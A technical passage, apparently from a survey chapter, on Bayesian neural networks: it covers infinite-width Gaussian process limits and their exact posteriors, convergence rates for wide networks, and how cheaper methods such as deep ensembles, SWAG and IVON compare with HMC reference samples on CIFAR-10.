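An exact answer for all regions together is possible in very small networks. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, restrict the inner weights to a finite set of values. Once the inner weights are fixed, the output layer is a linear model, and with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise its posterior has an exact formula, as in the two-weight example. The full posterior predictive distribution is then a weighted sum of Gaussians, one for each setting of the inner weights:

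$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big)$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is the posterior probability of setting $k$, so the formula gives every region its correct share. HMC needs gradients, so it cannot sample the discrete inner weights, and this posterior can't be used to test it directly. The number of terms also grows exponentially with the number of inner weights. With three possible values per weight, ten inner weights give 59,049 terms and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

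## How an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process with an exact posterior

Nobody can prove that a finite HMC run has covered a network's posterior. Infinitely wide networks avoid this problem for regression because their posterior has an exact formula. The formula relies on Neal's 1994 result that a network with random weights and one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the layer widens.

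A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its mean and kernel determine it completely, and from here on we take the prior mean to be zero everywhere. The kernel $K(x,x')$ is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. If this covariance is high, we can learn a lot about the function's value at one input by observing it at the other. The two-weight model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ from the first section is a Gaussian process with the kernel $10(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')$.

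### One hidden layer

Take a network with $m$ hidden units and, for simplicity, no biases (the constants that a network usually adds to each unit's input):

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\phi\big(g_j(x)\big),\qquad g_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}w_{jk}x_k$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, for example ReLU. Under the prior, all weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and each output weight $a_j$ has variance $\sigma_a^2/m$.

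Each term of the sum has its own weights, so the terms are independent and follow the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their sum becomes Gaussian as $m$ grows. Each term has variance $(\sigma_a^2/m)\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(g(x))^2]$, so the factor $1/m$ keeps the variance of the sum at $\sigma_a^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(g(x))^2]$ for every width. If the prior variance of the weights did not shrink, the output variance would grow in proportion to the width. The 2021 HMC runs on CIFAR-10 used a prior variance of 1/5 for every weight, so widening that network under the same prior would not lead to this limit.

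The same argument works for several inputs at once. The list of the function's values at $n$ inputs is a sum of $m$ independent random lists, so it becomes jointly Gaussian, as the definition of a Gaussian process requires. The kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_a^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(g(x))\,\phi(g(x'))\big]$$

where the average is over the random weights of a single hidden unit.

It also helps to look at the inner weights $w_{jk}$ separately. Once they are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the Gaussian variables $a_j$, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its kernel is then an average over the actual hidden units:

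$$\hat K(x,x')=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi\big(g_j(x)\big)\,\phi\big(g_j(x')\big)$$

Different inner weights give different kernels, but a wider layer averages over more units, so the kernels differ less. For $m$ ReLU units scaled so that $\hat K(x,x)$ has mean 1, the standard deviation of $\hat K(x,x)$ is $\sqrt{5/m}$, which is 0.71 for 10 units and 0.07 for 1,000. At infinite width, every draw of the inner weights gives the same kernel.

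### Deeper networks

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks one layer at a time. If the signals entering a layer's units are independent draws from a Gaussian process, the central limit theorem applies again to the signals that leave it. This gives a recursion for the kernel, which starts from the inputs:

$$K^0(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},\qquad K^{l}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big]$$

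Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the prior variance of the biases, and the prior variance of each weight is $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the number of units in the layer below. The pair $(z,z')$ is Gaussian with mean zero, so each step needs only its two variances and its covariance, which come from $K^{l-1}$. The average has a closed form for ReLU, and Lee and colleagues compute it numerically for other activations. The last kernel in the recursion defines the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

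Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one after another. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Alexander Matthews and colleagues, proved that the limit also holds when all the layers widen together. Later work extended the result to convolutional networks, attention layers and most other common architectures.

For a ReLU network without biases, take $\sigma_w^2=2$ and inputs scaled so that the function's prior variance is 1. If two inputs have correlation $\cos\theta$ at one layer, their correlation at the next is

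$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Inputs 60 degrees apart start with a correlation of 0.5, which rises to 0.609 after one hidden layer, 0.684 after two and 0.738 after three. As more layers are added, the correlation approaches 1 for every pair of inputs, so extremely deep networks of this kind give a prior in which the function is almost constant over inputs of the same length.

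### The exact posterior for regression

Let $y$ be the list of $n$ observed outputs and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the Gaussian noise in them. Write $\mathbf K$ for the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $\mathbf k$ for the list of kernel values between a new input $x$ and each training input. The posterior for $f(x)$ is Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\mu(x)=\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=K(x,x)-\mathbf k^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf k$$

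In the two-weight example, the kernel between the measured input $(1,1)$ and itself is 20 and the noise variance is $1/0.9\approx1.11$, so the formula gives a posterior variance of $20-20^2/21.11\approx1.05$ at that input. At $(1,-1)$, the kernel with the measured input is zero, so the variance stays at 20. Inverting the precision matrix of the weights gave the same two values earlier.

Suppose we observe, without noise, that a ReLU network with one hidden layer outputs 1 at a single input. If the prior variance is 1, the posterior at another input of the same length has mean $K$ and variance $1-K^2$, where $K$ is the kernel value for the two inputs.

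| Angle from the observed input | Kernel value and posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.881 | 0.224 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.629 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.899 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

At 60 degrees, the observation moves the mean most of the way to 1 but removes only 37% of the variance. In the opposite direction the observation has no effect, because a ReLU unit that is active at one input is off at the other. With an observation noise variance of 0.1, the mean at 60 degrees would be 0.554 and the variance 0.663. The variance also depends on the architecture. With three hidden layers and no noise, it would be 0.455 at 60 degrees.

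The formula for the variance does not include the outputs $y$. If the observed value had been 5 instead of 1, the mean at 60 degrees would be 3.05, but the variance would still be 0.629, even though a value of 5 is very surprising when the prior standard deviation is 1. This happens because the model treats the prior variances and the noise level as known. *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks* (Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan, 2025) instead puts an inverse-gamma prior, a standard choice for unknown variances, on the variances of the last layer and the noise. The posterior then converges to a Student-t process, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian process. The overall scale now also depends on the observed outputs, so surprising outputs widen the predictions.

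### The finite network's posterior converges to the same limit

The central limit theorem describes networks before they have seen data. To use the formula above as a reference, we also need the posterior of a finite network to approach it. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that it does whenever the prior over functions converges and the likelihood meets these conditions:

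- The likelihood depends on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs.
- As a function of those outputs, it is continuous, bounded and the same at every width.
- Its average under the limiting prior is greater than zero.

The reason is short. Let $\ell$ be the likelihood and $h$ any bounded, continuous quantity we want to average over the posterior. By Bayes' rule, its posterior average is a ratio of two prior averages:

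$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid D]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h\,\ell]}{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}$$

Both $h\ell$ and $\ell$ are bounded and continuous, so convergence of the prior makes the top and bottom of the ratio converge.

Gaussian noise with a fixed variance satisfies the conditions, and so does classification with a softmax function, which turns the network's outputs into class probabilities. Noise-free observations don't satisfy them, so the example in the table is best read as having very small noise. The posterior mean and variance need one more condition to converge, because outputs are unbounded and a tiny probability of an enormous output can shift an average. It is enough that the corresponding averages converge under the prior.

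Hron and colleagues checked the theorem with rejection sampling, which gives exact samples from a finite network's posterior. One draws all the weights from the prior, computes the network's outputs at the training inputs, and keeps the draw with probability

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2\Big)$$

Draws that fit the data well are kept more often, in exactly the proportions Bayes' rule requires. The samples are independent, so there is no Markov chain to get stuck.

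They used a network with three hidden layers, a single input and a noise variance of 0.01, and made two million proposals at each width.

| Units per layer | Accepted draws | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

As the width increased, the mean and variance of the accepted functions approached the values given by the NNGP formula until they were visually indistinguishable from them. They clearly differed from the prediction based on the neural tangent kernel, which describes wide networks trained by gradient descent. With 8,596 independent draws, the typical error in a posterior mean is only 1.1% of the posterior standard deviation, so a large discrepancy would have been visible despite sampling noise.

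Rejection sampling works only for tiny datasets. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, it would accept about 6% of prior draws given one observation of 1. Given ten such observations at inputs with uncorrelated function values, it would accept fewer than one draw in a trillion. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the theorem on a small problem, but it can't show how wide a network must be when it has thousands of training examples.

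### What happens to the weights

Hron and colleagues also proved that as the network widens, the posterior over its weights converges to the prior, apart from the bias of the output layer. This seems to contradict the result about functions, because the network appears to learn almost nothing from the data.

For example, suppose $m$ hidden units all output 1, so the function's value is $f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j w_j$, and give each $w_j$ a standard Gaussian prior. We observe $f$ once and get 1, with a noise variance of 0.1. The posterior for $f$ has mean 0.909 and variance 0.091, compared with 0 and 1 under the prior. But with 10,000 units, each weight has a posterior mean of only 0.009 and a variance of 0.9999. The small shifts in the weights add up to a large change in the mean of $f$, and small correlations between the weights greatly reduce its variance. Checking the weights one at a time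 would miss both effects, as in the linear network of Kobialka and colleagues.

The weight-space theorem does not cover them, for a similar reason. Networks of different widths have different numbers of weights, so their posteriors are not distributions over the same space. Hron and colleagues had to place all the weights in one infinite list, and convergence on this list concerns any fixed, finite selection of weights. It does not describe all the weights of one network together, because their number grows with width. They acknowledge that the result therefore gives little information about finite networks.

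In *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) measured the KL divergence over all the weights jointly and found that the weights as a whole do not return to the prior as width grows. In the simple case above, the divergence from posterior to prior, averaged under the prior, is 8.35 at every width. For real networks with Gaussian noise, they proved that this divergence approaches the one between the NNGP's prior and posterior over functions.

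They then changed coordinates so that the posterior does become simple. Once the inner weights are fixed, the output weights have an exact Gaussian posterior with some mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Replacing the output weights $w$ by

$$\varphi=\Sigma^{-1/2}(w-\mu)$$

turns this into a standard Gaussian at any width. The inner weights stay as they are, and the data affect their posterior only through the kernel $\hat K$ that they produce. In a very wide network all inner weights give nearly the same kernel, so the data hardly favour some over others. The joint posterior in the new coordinates therefore converges to a standard Gaussian, which is easy to sample, and reversing the change of coordinates gives approximate samples from the original posterior.

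At moderate widths, the new coordinates still make MCMC more efficient. On CIFAR-10, a Langevin sampler produced about ten times as many effectively independent samples per step for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The largest gain in any experiment was fiftyfold, and each step took at most 1.5 times as long. For a ResNet-20, a tenfold gain required about as many units in the last hidden layer as training examples. The method therefore doesn't make the reference posterior from the 2021 HMC runs easier to compute, because with their 40,960 training images and ten classes, the output layer alone would have over 400,000 weights, more than the entire network sampled in those runs.

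Hron and colleagues also note that a small KL divergence does not guarantee well-behaved gradients everywhere, but they prove that regions with badly behaved gradients hold a vanishing share of the posterior. A later paper, *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024), studies samplers whose proposals leave a standard Gaussian unchanged. It proves that in the new coordinates, their acceptance probability approaches 1 as the network widens, whatever the step size.

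### Hidden features and shared outputs

The fixed kernel makes the exact formula possible, but it also means that the hidden layers do not adapt to the data. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, list this as one of three drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights. The second is that a network's outputs become independent in the limit, even though they share hidden units, so learning about one output gives no information about the others. The third is that the weights of trained networks are correlated and take extreme values more often than Gaussian weights would.

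Apollonio and colleagues study an alternative prior from earlier work, in which each hidden unit has a random variance shared by all its outgoing weights. If a few units can have very large variances, a single unit may still matter in an infinitely wide layer, and averaging over units no longer fully fixes the kernel. The prior then converges to a mixture of Gaussian processes with a random kernel. For Gaussian noise, they show that the limiting posterior is also a mixture, in which the outputs remain dependent. The simple formula for the mean and variance no longer applies, because one has to average over kernels. The infinite-width posterior therefore depends on the choice of prior as well as on the architecture.

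### How wide is wide enough

A limit theorem does not give the error at a given width. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, derived the first convergence rate for posteriors. For regression with Gaussian noise, the Wasserstein distance between the finite network's posterior and the NNGP's is at most a constant divided by the width, if the kernel matrix of every layer is invertible. Without that condition, the bound is a constant divided by the square root of the width. Both bounds apply to the joint predictions for a fixed set of training and test inputs.

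In *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, Celli and Peccati (2025) obtained the faster rate for total variation and for any bounded, continuous likelihood. The invertibility condition is mild. It holds for continuous, non-polynomial activations if the network has biases and all the inputs differ. If the network has no biases, no input may be a multiple of another.

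A rate of one over the width is faster than one would expect from the central limit theorem. The random kernel $\hat K$ varies by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, but upward and downward variations largely cancel in the distribution of the output. In the ReLU example with one hidden layer, the output's variance is exactly 1 at every width. The output first differs from a Gaussian in its tails. Its excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and is zero for a Gaussian, is $15/m$. No faster rate is possible for the prior in general.

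The constant matters as much as the rate. If we scale the likelihood so that its maximum is 1, Celli and Peccati's bound on the total variation between the two posteriors is

$$\frac{D}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\ell_\infty]}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\ell_m]}\Big)$$

Here $D$ does not depend on the width, and $\mathbb{E}[\ell_m]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\ell_\infty]$ are the average likelihoods under the priors of the finite and the infinite network. With this scaling, the average likelihood is the acceptance rate of the rejection sampler. Hron and colleagues found a rate of 0.43% for their widest network. At that rate, the two factors after $D/m$ multiply to about 54,000, and each further observation usually makes them larger. Their experiment still showed close agreement, so the bound is probably very loose, and it gives no practical guarantee for a dataset of thousands of images.

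The number of inputs causes a similar difficulty even before any data are observed. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, examined an earlier bound on the distance between the two priors at $n$ inputs. Under a condition on the kernel, the bound grows like $\sqrt{n/m}$, so it is informative only if the number of units $m$ exceeds the number of inputs. They removed this growth by measuring the average error per input instead of the total. For one hidden layer with a polynomial activation, they proved that the largest error anywhere in a bounded region shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. ReLU and most other common activations are not polynomial, and for these they expect a slower rate that gets worse as the input dimension increases.

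*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) allows non-Gaussian weights and gives bounds that depend explicitly on depth, so they can also apply when depth and width grow together. Like the result of Wiederhold and colleagues, these bounds are for networks with random weights, not for posteriors.

### Large datasets and classification

Computing the posterior requires solving a system of equations with an $n\times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so time grows with the cube of $n$ and memory with its square. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes in double precision. Lee and colleagues ran exact regression on datasets of this size. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the matrix would take 13 terabytes, and solving the system would need about 17,000 times as many operations as for CIFAR-10.

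Classification has no such formula. A finite classifier's posterior still has an infinite-width limit, by the theorem of Hron and colleagues, but the softmax likelihood makes this limit non-Gaussian. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) approximates it with elliptical slice sampling, a form of MCMC. Each step draws a new function from the Gaussian process prior, forms an ellipse through it and the current function, and searches the ellipse for a function whose likelihood exceeds a random threshold. The sampler needs no gradients or step size, but with ten classes and 50,000 images it has to sample 500,000 function values. It is therefore again uncertain whether a finite chain has covered the posterior, although the many equivalent weight settings no longer complicate the problem.

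Many researchers avoid sampling by treating classification as regression. They replace each label with a list containing a 1 for the correct class and 0s for the others, apply the exact formula, and choose the class with the highest posterior mean. The posterior is exact for this regression model, but its Gaussian outputs can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are not class probabilities. Adlam and colleagues compared several rules for converting the outputs to probabilities. The choice of rule affects the measured distance between a classifier and this reference.

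### How well calibrated the limit is

Lee and colleagues treated image classification as regression and found that the NNGP's uncertainty correlated strongly with its prediction error. Adlam and colleagues tested the calibration of the softmax version on CIFAR-10 and compared it with finite networks of the same type, trained in the usual way with the same prior variances. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

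| Test images | Measure | Fully connected, trained | Fully connected, NNGP | Convolutional, trained | Convolutional, NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 48.7% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| | Calibration error | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy fog | Accuracy | 24.1% | 25.1% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| | Calibration error | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| House numbers | Average confidence | 54% | 34% | 72% | 46% |

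The NNGP was a little more accurate and much better calibrated in every comparison. In heavy fog, the two convolutional models were almost equally accurate, but the trained network's calibration error was three times the NNGP's. The photographs of house numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so a good model should give no class a high probability. The NNGP was less confident than the trained networks, but the convolutional version still gave its most probable class an average of 46%, compared with 10% for an even split.

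Adlam and colleagues conclude that the usual training procedure, rather than the prior, is partly responsible for the overconfidence of ordinary networks. Tuning all the network's settings separately improved its accuracy but left the calibration results broadly similar, which supports this conclusion. However, the two models differ in width as well as in how they learn from the data, and separating these causes would require the posterior of the finite network, which the experiment did not include. The comparison also used single trained networks, which are easier to beat than a deep ensemble. The convolutional NNGP's 61% accuracy is far below the nearly 90% that HMC reached with a ResNet-20.

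In regression, where the posterior is exact, the NNGP had the lowest or joint lowest error on five of eight small datasets, compared with methods including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Adlam and colleagues also added an infinitely wide final layer to a network already trained on other images. This gave competitive calibration and let them use much larger datasets, but they do not consider it a principled Bayesian method because the features come from ordinary training.

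## What comparison with HMC found about cheaper methods

The exact formula for infinitely wide networks does not describe the finite networks that people build. The main reference for finite networks is the set of HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues drew in 2021. Researchers have used these samples to rank methods that need less computation, and the rankings partly disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups used different measures and trained their networks differently.

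### The 2021 comparison

Izmailov and colleagues ran seven methods that need less computation than HMC on the ResNet-20 they had sampled with HMC, using the same 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They measured agreement and total variation on the ordinary test images and on corrupted copies, averaging the results for the copies over 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Three of the methods are versions of stochastic-gradient HMC. The cyclical version repeatedly raises and lowers its step size, so that the chain alternates between moving to new regions and sampling the one it has reached. The preconditioned version does this too, and gives each weight its own step size.

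| Method | Agreement, ordinary images | Total variation, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (SGD) | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
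| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |

None of the methods that need less computation agreed with HMC as closely as one HMC chain agreed with the other two, and they fell further short on corrupted images. The cyclical sampler came closest on every measure. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 89.63% and HMC's was 89.64%, but the two chose different classes for about 7% of those images.

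In the April 2021 preprint by Izmailov and colleagues, deep ensembles were slightly further from HMC in total variation on ordinary images (0.115) than SGLD (0.110) or plain stochastic-gradient HMC (0.109), although they write that the ensembles were closer. On corrupted images, the ensembles did agree with HMC more often than both samplers, but they led stochastic-gradient HMC by only 0.3 percentage points. The numbers better support their broader summary that a deep ensemble is about as close to HMC as SGLD is, and closer than mean-field inference. This surprised people who thought of ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative.

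The methods used different amounts of computation. The ensemble trained for 25,000 epochs in total, each SGLD chain for 10,000, and the mean-field fit for 800, including the training of the network it started from. Izmailov and colleagues also tuned every method for accuracy on validation data, so some might have come closer to HMC if they had been tuned for that instead.

HMC was underconfident on ordinary images, with confidence below accuracy. The deep ensemble and the mean-field fit were more confident than HMC and had the best calibration. SGLD and the preconditioned sampler matched HMC's confidence more closely, so they were also underconfident. Choosing a method by calibration would therefore have favored methods that approximated the posterior less closely. On corrupted images, the samplers closer to the posterior also tended to be less accurate than the deep ensemble or SGLD. This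 is a problem with the posterior itself, which a later section discusses.

### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

Later that year, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS invited anyone to match HMC's predictions. The light track used CIFAR-10. The extended track added MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, and UCI-Gap, a set of regression problems whose training data have a gap. Entrants had to use a prescribed network for each problem. For CIFAR-10, it was a version of AlexNet, which is older and simpler than the ResNet-20.

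The organisers scored the entrants' class probabilities for images by agreement and total variation, and their samples for the regression problems by Wasserstein distance. These scores were computed separately for each input, so they did not measure whether a method got joint predictions right. The competition's question-and-answer page, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, allowed data augmentation but said that the HMC sampler had not used it. Augmentation might therefore make a network more accurate while moving its predictions further from those of HMC.

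The winning team later published scores for the top three entries and for a newer version of its own method in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024).

| Measure | Multi-IVON (first) | Multi-SWAG (second) | Sequential anchored ensemble (third) | Multi-IVON, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 77.8% | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Total variation, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.204 |
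| Agreement, MedMNIST | 88.4% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Total variation, MedMNIST | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.097 |
| Wasserstein distance, regression | 0.094 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 0.075 |

IVON is a form of mean-field variational inference that works like an ordinary training algorithm. While it trains, it keeps a running estimate $h$ of how sharply the loss curves in the direction of each weight, and it sets that weight's variance to

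$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{\lambda(h+\delta)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. The two-weight example from the first section has one measurement, so $\lambda=1$, with $h=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$. These values give a variance of 1, the same underestimate as before. Multi-IVON trains several such Gaussians and averages their predictions with equal weight, so that the combination covers several modes (separate peaks of the posterior) even though each Gaussian is too narrow.

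Multi-SWAG combines several SWAG fits, using SGLD in place of ordinary training. An anchored ensemble is a deep ensemble whose penalty pulls each network's weights towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The sequential version saves time by starting each network from the previous one.

Multi-IVON won, although it was not the closest to HMC on every task. Multi-SWAG was marginally better on the medical images but much worse on regression. The CIFAR-10 scores come from a different network than the 2021 ones, so we can't tell much from them about whether the entries were better or worse than the methods in the earlier table, even though the scores are worse than in 2021, when most methods had agreement above 88%.

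In *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the competition's organisers, Wilson, Izmailov and colleagues, point out that all the winning entries approximated several modes, and they conclude that doing so matters more than researchers had assumed. They also argue that deep ensembles should not count as a "non-Bayesian" alternative to methods that fit a single mode. The evidence for the importance of covering several modes is suggestive at best. The two highest entries also modelled the spread of weights around each mode, so their success does not show which of the two features helped. Entrants also tune their methods heavily for a competition's particular tasks.

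### Several modes, or the spread around one

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) reused the HMC samples for the ResNet-20 and tested the two ingredients separately. They evaluated each method as a single run and as an ensemble of several independent runs. Their plain mean-field method was Bayes by Backprop, and they also included IVON. In the table, severe corruption means the highest of the five intensities, and average confidence is calculated from their accuracy and signed calibration figures.

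| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Total variation, severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 90.3% | 83.5% | | | |
| Single network | 92.5% | 97.0% | 90.6% | 0.172 | 0.390 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 0.161 | 0.353 |
| IVON | 84.2% | 81.8% | 87.4% | 0.145 | 0.290 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.132 | 0.277 |
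| SWAG | 92.1% | 87.9% | 91.0% | 0.130 | 0.277 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 0.144 | 0.310 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop | 92.9% | 91.1% | 93.0% | 0.122 | 0.247 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 0.116 | 0.234 |
| Ensemble of SWAG fits | 94.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% | 0.107 | 0.228 |
| Ensemble of IVON fits | 88.1% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 0.107 | 0.224 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that SWAG, dropout and IVON approximate the posterior better than a deep ensemble, and that describing a single mode well matters most. Their conclusion relies on ranking the methods by total variation from HMC. By that measure, IVON only ties with the deep ensemble on ordinary images and does better as the corruption gets worse. When the methods are ranked by agreement with HMC instead, the deep ensemble beats all three on ordinary images.

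Replacing a single network with a SWAG fit, which adds spread around one mode, lowers the total variation by 0.042 but raises agreement by only 0.4 percentage points. Replacing it with a deep ensemble, which adds more modes, lowers the total variation by 0.028 and raises agreement by 1.7 points. An ensemble of SWAG fits gets nearly the full benefit of both. So on this network, spread helps more with matching HMC's probabilities, while extra modes help more with matching its choice of class. Dropout fits this pattern less well, since it raises agreement by 1.4 points on its own.

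Seligmann and colleagues estimate that SWAG and dropout take about as long to train as one ordinary network, IVON about three times as long and Bayes by Backprop about five times. A deep ensemble takes one network's training time multiplied by its number of members. SWAG therefore trains in a fraction of the time a deep ensemble needs, and it gets closer to HMC as measured by total variation.

Rank-1 variational inference, a more compact variational method, also did well. It learns fixed weights for each layer and multiplies them by the product of two random vectors, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. With four components for the random vectors, it reached a total variation of 0.116, level with the ensemble of dropout networks, using about four times the computation of a single network. A Laplace approximation that restricted the uncertainty to the last layer did much worse,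 scoring 0.169, barely better than the single network it was built on.

### Why the two rankings differ

The findings of the 2021 and 2023 studies conflict less than their summaries do. Izmailov and colleagues did not test SWAG or dropout on CIFAR-10. Ordinary mean-field inference, the only simple variational method in both studies, was further from HMC than the deep ensemble in each.

The deep ensemble's own distance from HMC did rise, from 0.115 to 0.144. This may be partly because Seligmann and colleagues generally used five ensemble members, compared with 50 in the 2021 ensemble.

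The training also differed. A single network reached 83.4% accuracy in 2021 and 92.5% in 2023, a gain typical of data augmentation. If the 2023 networks did train on augmented images, they were fitting different data from the HMC chains, and one would not expect them to reproduce the same posterior. Their higher accuracy by itself also limits how closely their predictions can match HMC's. The 2023 ensemble classified 94.4% of the images correctly and HMC 90.3%, so they must have chosen different classes for at least 4.1% of the images. In 2021, the gap in accuracy was only about one point.

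Differences in confidence explain much of the rest. For any image, the total variation between two predictions is at least as large as the difference between their highest probabilities. The 2023 deep ensemble had an average confidence of 94.1%, against 83.5% for HMC, so its total variation from HMC had to be at least 0.106, almost three quarters of its score of 0.144. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.044 for SWAG and 0.006 for the ensemble of SWAG fits, whose average confidence nearly equals HMC's.

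For IVON the minimum is only 0.017, but its total variation was 0.145. IVON has about the right overall confidence but assigns it to the wrong images or classes. The deep ensemble and IVON therefore get the same score for quite different faults, and a user who can rescale a method's confidence afterwards would probably prefer the ensemble.

### Mean-field fits in deeper networks

Mean-field inference did badly in both studies, but its assumption that all weights are independent may not be the reason. As evidence against this explanation, Seligmann and colleagues cite *Liberty or Depth* (2020), in which Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal argue that deep networks do not need complicated posterior approximations, because several layers of independent weights can together behave like one layer of correlated weights.

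The two-weight example shows how this can work. Independent Gaussians for $w_1$ and $w_2$ could not match the true covariance. Now add a layer, so that the model becomes $f(x)=a(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$ and the old weights are the products $w_1=ab_1$ and $w_2=ab_2$. Let the three new weights be independent. Give $a$ mean 0 and variance 4.74, and give $b_1$ and $b_2$ means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1/9 each. Then

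$$\operatorname{Var}(w_1)=4.74\,\big(1+\tfrac19\big)\approx5.26,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(w_1,w_2)=4.74\times1\times(-1)=-4.74$$

These are the variance and covariance of the exact posterior, so the output variances at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are also correct, at 1.05 and 20. The shared factor $a$ creates the correlation, although no two of the new weights are correlated.

This proves only that a good approximation exists. Variational training may find a different one, and adding a layer also changes the prior over functions. The 2023 results suggest that the training matters a lot. Bayes by Backprop and IVON both fit a Gaussian with independent weights to the same network, but Bayes by Backprop had a total variation of 0.161 and an average confidence of 94%, while IVON had 0.145 and 82%. Their settings also differed. For example, Seligmann and colleagues reduced the pull towards the prior to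 a fifth of its proper strength in Bayes by Backprop.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a direct test of the argument about depth, using HMC samples as the reference for mean-field fits. The networks have zero to nine hidden layers of 16 units and classify small pictures of clothing. Each HMC chain starts at the best mean-field fit, which helps it find a mode quickly. But the chain then mostly samples the region that the mean-field method has already found, so the test can check the fit's shape there but cannot detect regions the fit has missed. The HMC samples may also be less reliable for the deeper ReLU networks, which are the ones the argument is about.

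Toure and Stephens (2026) deliberately build the same kind of factor into the approximation in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. They write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $W=AB^\top$, and fit independent Gaussians to the entries of $A$ and $B$, so weights that share a factor are correlated, as in the example. The method needs up to 33 times fewer parameters than a deep ensemble of five networks. It detects unfamiliar inputs much better than ordinary mean-field inference, though the ensemble can have a better likelihood on familiar data.

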